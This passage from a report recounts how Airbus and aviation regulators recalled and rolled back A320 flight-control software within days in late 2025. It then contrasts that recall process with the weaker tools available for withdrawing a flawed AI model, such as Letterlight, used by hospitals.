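On Friday 28 November, Airbus told its operators in *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) to return to the earlier version, L103+, before the next flight, and warned that EASA would probably ground aircraft that had not been switched back. EASA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) the same day, and it took effect at 23:59 UTC on Saturday, about 32 hours after Airbus signed its notice. Airlines could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base.

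Airbus (2025) reported that by Monday fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work. This means over 98% needed no further work after three days, though some of those may never have needed the change. Reuters' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* (2025) reported that several airlines had lowered their estimates after engineers checked individual jets.

Airbus acted before there was proof that the computer was at fault, and EASA's order called it only a "possible" contributing factor. The notice was marked confidential, but on the day it went out, Hepher (2025) described its contents in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*. The leak did little damage because nobody can use a solar flare to attack an aircraft, and Airbus had announced the problem itself that day.

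The notice was less frank about the flight itself, describing a "brief and limited loss of altitude" on an otherwise uneventful flight, which is hard to reconcile with the reported injuries and diversion. An airline that read only that description might have waited, but the notice also explained that the flaw could, in the worst case, break up an aircraft, and it gave airlines no choice about timing.

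Several things made the response fast. A safe earlier version existed, and Airbus estimated that the work would take three hours per aircraft. Engineers could confirm the change by reading a part number. Airlines had trained staff on duty and a channel for urgent notices. The chief executive of Flyadeal, a Saudi airline, told Reuters that he heard at about 9pm and was back at work by 9.30. Airbus asked airlines for an acknowledgement and a report within a week of the work. Above all, no airline could legally carry passengers on an affected aircraft until the work was finished.

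The authorities could also reach the owners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent its own order directly to all known American owners and operators on 28 November, and the order bound each of them on receipt. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), it covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the work. The FAA formally published the order more than five weeks later, for anyone the direct notice had missed.

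Even so, the notice listed no serial numbers, and Airbus did not have current information on which aircraft ran which version. At least one major airline had too few of the devices that load the software, and some older jets needed new computers. The definition of a repaired aircraft also took time to settle. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July 2026. It described the affected computers more clearly and permitted the installation of later ones without the flaw.

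Most of these conditions don't hold for hospitals and other AI operators. No authority keeps a register of who runs Letterlight, and none can suspend it everywhere by Saturday night. An earlier version may no longer be available, or may have the same flaw. A version name is also less precise than a part number because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a single model family can have many versions, modes and access routes. A hospital may have nobody on duty who knows how to test a model, and it can't stop treating patients the way an airline can ground an aircraft.

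A vendor that hosts its model could move every customer back to a safe version in minutes, whereas Airbus needs an engineer to connect a cable in each cockpit.
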